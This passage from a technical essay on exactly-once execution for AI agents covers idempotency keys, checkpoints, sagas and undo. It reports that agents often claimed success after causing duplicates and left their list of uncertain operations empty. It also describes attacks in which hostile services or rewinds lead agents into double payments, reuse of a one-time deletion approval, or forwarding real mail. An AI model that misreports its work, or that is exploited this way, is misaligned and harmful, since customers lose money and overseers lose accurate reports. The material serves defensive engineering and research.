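Mansoor and colleagues' program calculates the key once and reuses it for its own retries, which is safe. But calculating the key again can produce a different one. Suppose an agent tries to issue a refund at 14:59:58, gets a timeout and calls the tool again at 15:00:03. The agent, action and payload are the same, but the time bucket has changed, so the key is different. The server treats the second call as new and may issue a second refund.

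If calls are equally likely at any moment, the chance that a retry falls into another bucket is d/B, where d is the time between the attempts and B is the length of a bucket. With five-minute buckets and a retry after 30 seconds, the chance is 30/300, or 10%.

Longer buckets reduce this risk but make the server more likely to mistake a separate, identical order for a retry. Suppose a customer orders two identical $25 gift cards for the same person, and the agent requests one at 15:01 and the other at 15:03. Both calls have the same key, so the server returns the first result again and issues only one card. One-hour buckets reduce the chance of missing a retry sent 30 seconds later to under 1%, but the server can then merge identical orders made up to an hour apart.

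No choice of B solves both problems, because the time of a call doesn't show whether the caller meant it as a repeat. AWS has the caller indicate this with a token. It tells customers to use a new token for each virtual machine they want to start, so someone who wants two identical machines sends two tokens.

In a code-based plan, an idempotency key can combine the plan's number, the action and the record, as in "plan-58-mail-1042". A retry has the same key whenever it runs. If the company later emails the customer again, the new plan has a new number and so a new key. The reviewer can see in the script that each action gets its own key. Stripe advises against putting personal data such as email addresses in a key, so an invoice identifier is a better choice for the record.

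### Checking before a retry

Mansoor and colleagues' program uses idempotency keys, but it also reads the remote state after an unclear result and retries only if the intended effect is missing.

They tested this with an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and simulated services with deliberate faults. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the ordinary agent caused a duplicate effect in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for the agent with the program. In the other task, recording an invoice, the rates were 76% and 20%. The ordinary agent was a weak baseline because it was instructed to retry without checking, and each figure comes from only 25 runs.

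In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with about 28% for the full program. The difference may be due to chance, but Mansoor and colleagues point out that a retry creates another opportunity for a duplicate, and that a check can't help if it reads outdated data.

### The LIMBO benchmark

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, examined this weakness on a much larger scale with the benchmark LIMBO. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents' tasks include charging two or three customers and then telling the finance department. Each task ends with an instruction to do everything exactly once.

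LIMBO can cause twelve kinds of fault. In four of them the agent sees a timeout, but the service may have ignored the request, may have already carried it out, or may carry it out later, after a fixed or variable delay. Other faults include a 500 error, a batch that stops halfway and a request that the network delivers twice. Four more are plain errors, such as a rate limit, where the service has done nothing. A ledger records every effect, and an extra charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

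Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate.

| Fault | What the agent saw | What the service had done | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Timeout | Carried out the request | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | Error 500 | Carried out the request | 8% |
| Late commit | Timeout | Nothing yet, but it carried out the request 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
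| Double delivery | Success | Carried out the request twice | 74% |

The strong models handled lost replies well because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of lost-reply episodes and 47% of those with a misleading error.

This check failed when a request took effect late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a product announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. Then it listed the posts once more, finished its other work and reported that the task was complete. The original request took effect 90 seconds after the model sent it, so the announcement appeared twice.

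Waiting didn't help the agents either. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending the request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them used services whose lists take a few minutes to show new entries, a property known as eventual consistency. The agents waited for the documented delay, but counted it from the timeout instead of from the unknown moment when the write would take effect.

The agent sees no sign of double delivery, so only an idempotency key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate. The rate was 74% or 75% for all eight models in the main comparison, strong or weak, because it depended almost entirely on whether the service accepted a key or was idempotent without one.

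Agents caused duplicates less often when they had no way to check a write (13% of cases) than when they could look up the result of a write that accepted no idempotency key (about 30%). With no way to check, the strong models usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had really happened, but when they could look up the result, they trusted a list that didn't yet show the late write.

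These figures describe what happens after a fault. LIMBO injects the faults itself, so it doesn't measure how often real services lose replies or finish requests late.

### Why no check is enough

Li proves that, for writes that aren't idempotent and don't accept a key, a better model couldn't solve the problem of late commits by checking more carefully. Suppose a request times out at time t₀. In the first case, the server never carries out the request. In the second, the server carries it out at t₀ + δ. Let λ be the time a completed write takes to show up when the caller reads the data.

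1. Take any strategy that always completes the task within time T in the first case. The only way to complete it is to send the request again, so the strategy does this by t₀ + T.
2. Now suppose that in the second case the delay δ is longer than T + λ. Until the original request takes effect, every read gives the same result as in the first case.
3. The strategy can act only on what the caller has seen. Since the caller has seen the same things in both cases, it sends the request again in the second case too.
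4. The original request then takes effect as well, so the server has carried out the action twice.

The argument doesn't depend on any property of language models, so it applies equally to a person or a script. The caller can still give up on completing the task or ask someone who can see inside the service. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than a time Δ after the timeout, the caller can also wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check, but few services publish such a limit.

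Li's second result is that idempotency keys solve the problem, assuming that the service carries out each key's request at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The caller keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives a confirmation, so the action happens at least once. Every copy has that key, including a late original and any copy the network adds, so the action also happens at most once, and therefore exactly once.

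The proof fails if the service deletes the key before a late copy of the request arrives, because the service then treats that copy as a new request. It also fails if the caller changes the key between attempts.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li tested each solution with four of the models. In the waiting tests, software around the agent held back a repeated write for a set time and then checked whether the original had taken effect. In the key tests, every write that wasn't already idempotent accepted an idempotency key. The late request took effect either 90 seconds after the agent sent it or after a random delay between 40 seconds and two hours.

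| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Average time | Exactly once, random delay | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | – | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys available, the agent decides | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |
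| Keys available, software adds them | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting worked slightly better than idempotency keys when the delay was short and known. When the delay was random, an hour's wait was still too short in 18% of the simulated cases. The exact success rates depend on how Li chose the random delays, but any fixed wait will miss some requests if the delay has no upper limit.

The keys didn't prevent every duplicate because agents sometimes omitted or changed them. In 432 late-commit cases, the agent retried with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these cases produced a duplicate. Twice, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. Li suggests that the software around the model should assign one fixed key to each intended action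 and replace any other key the model supplies.

In a broader test with eight kinds of fault, including some where the service had not carried out the request, making keys available cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without any other change. The instruction to act exactly once may have helped. When Li removed it in tests without the extra keys, duplicates after late commits rose from 58% to 71%.

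### What the agent reports afterwards

In 90% of the 1,279 main-test episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. In 80%, it also left the list of uncertain operations empty.

Some of these reports may have been accurate when the agent wrote them, because the late request hadn't taken effect yet. When a request was delivered twice, the agent saw only a normal success message. But an agent that had resent a request after a timeout could at least have listed it as uncertain. The agent's report probably won't mention duplicates, so a company that wants to find them has to check the service's own records some time after the run.

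### Retries that the script doesn't show

LIMBO's agents could think about what to do after a timeout, whereas a script can only follow its code and the libraries it uses. Many client libraries resend failed requests automatically, so a single call in the script may send several requests.

Stripe's libraries, for example, can retry automatically, and the default number of retries depends on the library, its version and the client's setup. In Ruby, the line `Stripe.max_network_retries = 2` allows two retries for every call. That line usually goes in a settings file, which someone reading the plan won't see.

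The invoice script makes 2n + 2 remote calls for n invoices. With r automatic retries, it can send up to

(r + 1)(2n + 2)

requests. For 12 invoices and two retries, that is 78 requests instead of 26. A gateway between the script and the service may add retries of its own.

These retries are usually harmless at Stripe. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* says that Stripe's Ruby library sends an idempotency key when it retries, and waits longer between successive attempts. Retrying a request to a mail service that doesn't accept these keys could send a customer several copies of an email.

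Li tested the second situation by adding a layer that repeated failed requests up to three times without telling the model. Across the faults in that test, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The strongest models no longer had an advantage on lost replies, because the layer sent the duplicate before any error reached them.

A hidden retry can also cause code that checks for conflicts to treat its own change as someone else's. The earlier version of the invoice loop sends a version tag with each cancellation and skips the invoice if the server returns error 412. Suppose the server cancels invoice 1042 but the reply gets lost. The library sends the request again, but the cancellation has changed the tag, so the server returns error 412. The script then skips the invoice and doesn't email the customer, even though its own first request cancelled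 the invoice. An idempotency key prevents this if the server looks up the key before it compares the tags, because the server then answers the retry with the original success message.

A reviewer can ask for a loop that treats the two services differently. Here the billing service accepts keys and the mail service doesn't:

```python
for inv in approved:
    billing.cancel_invoice(id=inv.id, if_match=inv.tag,
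                           key="plan-58-cancel-" + inv.id)
    text = "We have cancelled invoice " + inv.number + "."
    try:
        mail.send(to=inv.email, body=text, retries=0)
    except Timeout:
        unsure.append(inv.id)    # the email may or may not have gone out
```

The library can safely retry the cancellation, as long as it uses the same key and finishes before the key expires. The script tries to send the email only once, and if no reply arrives, it records the outcome as unknown. An employee can check the mail service's list of sent messages later, when a delayed email has had time to appear, and write to any customer who didn't receive one.

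Setting `retries=0` stops only the client library from resending the request. If the network delivers the email request twice, the customer still receives two copies, and no change to the script can prevent that. The company can probably accept this risk for a message about a cancelled invoice, but the reviewer would have good reason to insist on a service that accepts idempotency keys for a payment to a supplier.

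## Varying responses, resumed runs and undoing a half-finished plan

An idempotency key makes one request safe to repeat. Repeating or reversing a whole plan is harder, because a second run of the same script may receive different responses, and the first run may have left effects behind.

### Why two runs of one script differ

Other users keep changing the remote state, so a customer who pays between two runs disappears from the second list. Two reads can return different results even if nobody changes anything between them. An eventually consistent service keeps several copies of its data, and a payment may reach one copy a few seconds before another. A run that reads the slower copy in that time still lists the paid invoice as overdue.

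Long lists cause a less obvious problem because many services return them one page at a time. Suppose the billing service returns 100 overdue invoices per page, and a script cancels everything on one page before requesting the next. With 340 overdue invoices, it cancels the first 100, and the other 240 move up. The second page now starts at the original invoice 201, so the script cancels 201 to 300. The remaining 140 invoices take up only two pages, so the script receives an empty third page and finishes without an error.

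Reading every page before the first cancellation solves this, but other users can still shift the list while the script reads it. If a customer on the first page pays, invoice 101 moves up to position 100, which the script has already passed, so the script skips it. If a new invoice appears near the top, invoice 100 moves down and the script reads it twice. Some services avoid this with a cursor, which marks the last record the caller received instead of counting positions.

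The circumstances of a call matter too:

- **Rate limits:** If the service accepts 100 requests a minute, a run with 12 invoices never reaches the limit. A fast run with 340 could use one request for the list and 99 for cancellations, then fail. If another program shares the limit, the run fails earlier.
- **Clocks:** At midnight in the server's time zone, every unpaid invoice due that day becomes overdue. Runs at 23:59 and 00:01 could have very different lists.
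- **Random choices:** A server may generate a random identifier for a new record or send each request to a randomly chosen copy of its software.

### From different responses to different effects

A branch can turn a small difference in a response into a large difference in effects. With the limit of 20 invoices suggested earlier, a list of 20 leads to 20 cancellations, and a list of 21 leads to none.

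Each write can also end in several ways. The service may carry out the request and confirm it, refuse it, never receive it, or carry it out and have its reply lost. With these four outcomes per call, three calls have 4³ = 64 possible sequences of outcomes. Cancelling 12 invoices and sending 12 emails takes 24 calls, which gives

4²⁴ = 281,474,976,710,656

or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ sequences. A program that checked a million of them per second would need almost nine years.

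That count assumes that the script continues after every outcome. The original script stops at the first error, so it has only 3 × 24 + 1 = 73 possible sequences, one for each of the three kinds of failure at each of the 24 calls and one in which every call succeeds. This makes it much easier to review, but 72 of those sequences end early.

A reviewer can still check a script that continues after errors by examining only one pass through the loop, provided that what happens to one invoice doesn't affect the others. The script can't distinguish a lost request from a lost reply, so each call has three distinguishable results instead of four. If the script sends an email only after a confirmed cancellation, the reviewer has five cases to check per pass.

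| Cancellation | Email | What the company knows | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Confirmed | Both writes succeeded | None |
| Confirmed | Refused | The customer doesn't know about the cancellation | Correct the address and send the email |
| Confirmed | No reply | The email may have gone out | Check the list of sent messages later |
| Refused | Not attempted | The invoice is still open | Report it to the reviewer |
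| No reply | Not attempted | The invoice may be cancelled | Repeat the request with the same idempotency key |

A tester can trigger each of the five cases once with mock responses. But the grouping fails if the invoices affect one another. For example, once the script reaches a rate limit, the service may refuse every later cancellation. A hidden rule might also depend on the number of cancellations, much as the workflow in World of Workflows counted an employee's assets before lowering their clearance. The script can limit the damage by stopping after a few refusals in a row.

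### Restarting from a log

Suppose the machine running the original script crashes after cancelling the fifth of 12 invoices but before emailing the customer about it. If the script starts again from the top, its new list will contain only the seven invoices that are still overdue, so the fifth customer will never receive an email.

Durable execution avoids this by saving each response in a log as it arrives. At the time of the crash, the log has ten entries: the original list, four cancellations with their four emails, and the fifth cancellation. After the restart, the script runs from its first line, but the durable execution software returns the logged responses for the first ten calls without contacting any service. The script's next call, which sends the fifth email, is the first to reach a service after the restart.

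This works only if the script is deterministic, meaning it makes the same calls in the same order whenever it receives the same responses. Suppose a script sends emails right away if it is before 17:00 and otherwise schedules them for the next morning. It sends one at 16:59, crashes, and restarts at 17:05. The log contains a response to `mail.send`, but the script now calls `mail.schedule`, so the logged response doesn't match the call. The usual remedy is to log clock readings and random values too, so the restarted script receives the old ones.

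The script can also crash after a service has acted but before the log has saved the response. The restarted script then sends that request again, so the request still needs an idempotency key. If the restart comes hours later, the logged list is hours old, which makes version tags on the remaining cancellations more important.

### When a model writes the request again

An approved script suits durable execution because its text stays the same. An agent that chooses its calls one at a time has no fixed script. Many agent frameworks instead save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation, progress or files. After a crash, the framework restores a checkpoint and the model writes the next call again, which may differ from the one it wrote before.

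*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can defeat protection against duplicates. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the model writes the request again with a new reference number. The bank treats it as a new transfer, so Bob receives $1,000.

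The test used Claude Code running Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All 10 runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate transfer, compared with none of the 10 runs without one. The checkpoint was placed just before the transfer, so the result shows that a badly timed restore can duplicate a transfer but doesn't measure how often such restores happen.

A second experiment tested single-use approvals. An employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, lets the agent delete it, and then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent still has the approval token but no memory of using it, so the employee can direct it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but the server refused every attempt when it kept a record of used tokens.

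ACRFence, the proposed defence, would log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference number had changed, the agent would receive the old response. If the recipient or amount had changed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly approved a new course of action. But Zheng and colleagues haven't implemented it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be tricked.

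A code-based plan can have the same weakness. If the script generates a random reference number and someone restarts the script without a log, the bank again receives a new number. A reference number built from the plan's number and the record stays the same after a restart.

### Effects that a checkpoint doesn't reverse

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these problems in five agent systems. The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each system, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and repeated the steps that followed. In 67.7% of the 1,735 runs, at least one repetition differed in a way that could affect the task's outcome.

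In 2.3% of the runs, a lasting outside effect remained but the restored agent had no record of it. Wu and colleagues attribute this low rate mainly to the tasks, few of which changed anything on an outside service. An agent that regularly cancels invoices would have many more opportunities to fail this way.

One of their attacks caused a double payment in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. A user approved one invoice, and the agent paid it and requested a receipt in the same step. The attacker's receipt service returned an error, so the step never finished and LangGraph saved no new checkpoint. When the agent resumed, the invoice still appeared approved and unpaid, so the agent paid it again under the same approval.

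In another attack, a rollback restored the agent's state but not the remote service's. An agent was preparing a forwarding rule for a test mailbox, using a mail service that applied each request to whichever mailbox was selected. The agent created the rule on the test mailbox, then selected a real one to inspect it. After the rollback, the agent's history again showed the test mailbox as selected, but the mail service still had the real one selected. When the agent repeated its request, the service applied the rule to the real mailbox and began forwarding real mail.

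Changing the order of acting and recording doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and deliberately caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint. When the agent acted first, 90 workflows failed, because the agent could repeat an action it had no record of. When it recorded the action first, 93 failed, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened. They recommend safeguards outside the checkpoint system, such as idempotency keys or a durable record of effects.

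Rewinding can still be useful for work on local files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent that gets stuck return to an earlier checkpoint with a summary of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The system restores the files in the agent's workspace but can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It avoids repeating calls made before the checkpoint by reading their results from a log.

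When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's conversation but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. An agent that rewinds after changing remote state might have similar trouble. For example, its conversation could go back to a point before it cancelled five invoices, while the invoices stay cancelled.

The same study shows that agents' results vary even without remote services. The researchers ran each combination of task, model and strategy three times, with the models set to always choose the most likely next word. In 25.3% of the combinations, some runs succeeded and others failed.

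### Sagas and compensating actions

If the company can't or doesn't want to resume a half-finished plan, it may try to reverse what the plan has done. The standard method, the saga, comes from databases. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced it as a way to run long transactions without making shorter ones wait. A saga divides a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, so other users can work in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions run to amend the steps that did.

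If each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ, and the fourth step fails, the saga runs

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A trip might consist of a flight, a hotel and a train. If the hotel is full, the saga cancels the flight.

A compensating action is a new call, so it doesn't erase the original one. A refund returns a customer's money, but the account shows both a payment and a refund, and the payment company may keep a fee. Other users can also see and act on the result of each step before the saga ends, which a single database transaction would normally prevent.

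### The invoice script after five invoices

Suppose the original script cancels five invoices and emails the five customers, and then the billing service rejects the sixth cancellation. The script stops before it creates the repository.

| Effect so far | Possible compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Five cancelled invoices | Reopen each invoice, if the service allows it | A record of both changes, and any webhooks already sent |
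| Five emails | Send five corrections | Five customers with two contradictory messages |

The company probably shouldn't undo the five cancellations. They were correct and don't depend on the sixth invoice, so it makes more sense to report the refusal and continue with the rest. Undoing completed steps makes sense when they are useless or harmful without the others, such as a flight booking to a city where the traveller has no hotel.

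If the company does want all 12 cancellations or none, the script should put the emails last:

```python
cancelled = []
for inv in approved:
    billing.cancel_invoice(id=inv.id, if_match=inv.tag,
                           key="plan-58-cancel-" + inv.id)
    cancelled.append(inv)

# The script reaches this point only if every cancellation succeeded
for inv in cancelled:
    text = "We have cancelled invoice " + inv.number + "."
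    mail.send(to=inv.email, body=text)
```

If the sixth cancellation fails now, the company can reopen five invoices before the script has emailed anyone. The billing service might still send its own messages, which the script can't delay.

### Agent systems with undo

Tools for undoing an agent's actions are still at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep data between tasks and found more research on storing and retrieving this data than on governing or recovering it.

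In *GoEX* (2024), Patil, Zhang and colleagues describe an early design that pairs each action with an inverse. The program looks up the inverse of a call in a table. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and the program records whether it worked. They acknowledge that this gives no guarantee and accept that the model may be wrong once for each new call. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves. For actions with no inverse, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the agent's access instead. The paper reports no measurements of how often the inverses work.

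*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. The design pairs each booking in a trip with its cancellation, subject to the airline's or hotel's fees. But the experiments used scheduling puzzles, such as replanning a Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed flight. Changing an entry in a schedule has no outside effects, so the experiments don't show whether the method can reverse real bookings.

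*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. The system holds back irreversible actions, such as sending emails, until the rest of the task has succeeded and no earlier conflicting work remains. Meanwhile, the agent receives a reply that the email is queued.

The test used 500 runs in which the email should not have gone out because of a problem such as a failed tool, a timeout or outdated data.

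| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 of 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |

Compensating actions did badly because they start only after the email has been sent. In another 500 runs where the email was supposed to go out, all the methods delivered it, so Atomix didn't achieve its result by blocking everything. Two older methods also sent no emails by mistake, but only after the researchers had written extra code for the email tool.

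Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from ordinary faults. In 30 simulated retail tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, the agent finished 17 cleanly with Atomix and 16 by restoring a checkpoint. It finished no more than two cleanly with any of the six other methods.

Holding back several irreversible actions until the end of a task doesn't make them succeed or fail together. If a task ends by sending 12 emails, the mail service may accept six and then stop responding. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only support from the services could prevent this.

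Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back more of the agent's work, making local changes on a separate copy of its files and putting every outside action in a queue. It checks the whole task before applying the changes and releasing the queue. In 45 test workflows with a harmful step, an ordinary agent carried out the harmful action every time, methods modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. But Chen and colleagues built the workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, the kind Cordon is designed to catch.

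In a separate test of 15 failed runs, Cordon restored the local files well enough for the task to continue every time, and the restoration typically took about four milliseconds. The best method based on the version-control program Git succeeded in 12 runs. These results don't extend to outside services. Once Cordon has released an action, it can only record what happened and help someone compensate for it. The researchers also exclude services that change during a task and tools with effects that Cordon can't observe.

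Atomix could run the invoice script's cancellations immediately, if its settings list `reopen_invoice` as the inverse, and hold only the emails. The script would receive real responses, but customers might see a cancellation that is later undone. Cordon would hold the cancellations too, so there would be nothing to undo, but the script would have no real responses to check. A reviewer could read the held requests in either queue before their release, including the actual invoice numbers and addresses.

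### Whether undo can replace prediction

Patil and colleagues argue that people can often judge an action's result more easily than the code that produces it. If a person can undo a bad result, they may not need to predict it. The argument is attractive for remote calls, because reading the code reveals little about their results, but it depends on three conditions.

First, someone has to know what the call changed. In World of Workflows, assigning an asset also lowered the employee's clearance. Taking the asset back wouldn't necessarily restore the clearance, and a person who looked only at the asset would think the undo had worked. A complete log of changes would help, and reading it afterwards is easier than predicting its contents, but the company may not have one.

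Second, the inverse has to work. It is a remote call too, so the service can reject it, its reply can get lost, and it can have hidden effects. PocketOS recovered its deleted database, but only because Railway had separate backups that the customer couldn't use directly. Undoing an action may also require broader permissions than the action itself. The inverse of `create_repository` is deleting a repository, so an agent that can undo its own mistake may also be able to delete other repositories.

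Third, nobody may have acted on the result in the meantime. Let f be the change made by the original call, h the changes other people make afterwards, and g the undo. A successful undo should leave the remote state as if only the other people's changes had happened:

g(h(f(s))) = h(s)

An undo that restores an old value can overwrite a colleague's later change, just as a retry can. A version tag prevents the overwrite, but then the undo fails and a person has to decide what the value should be.

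Sometimes other people act on a mistake before it is undone. If a script wrongly raises a customer's credit limit from $100 to $250 and the customer places a $200 order, lowering the limit again doesn't cancel the order. Making a public repository private doesn't retrieve the copies strangers have downloaded. A customer who reads that an invoice no longer exists may spend the money meant for it.

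A company that relies on undo therefore still has to decide in advance which calls are reversible. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a wrong decision by labelling email as reversible. Atomix then no longer held the messages back, and 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out.
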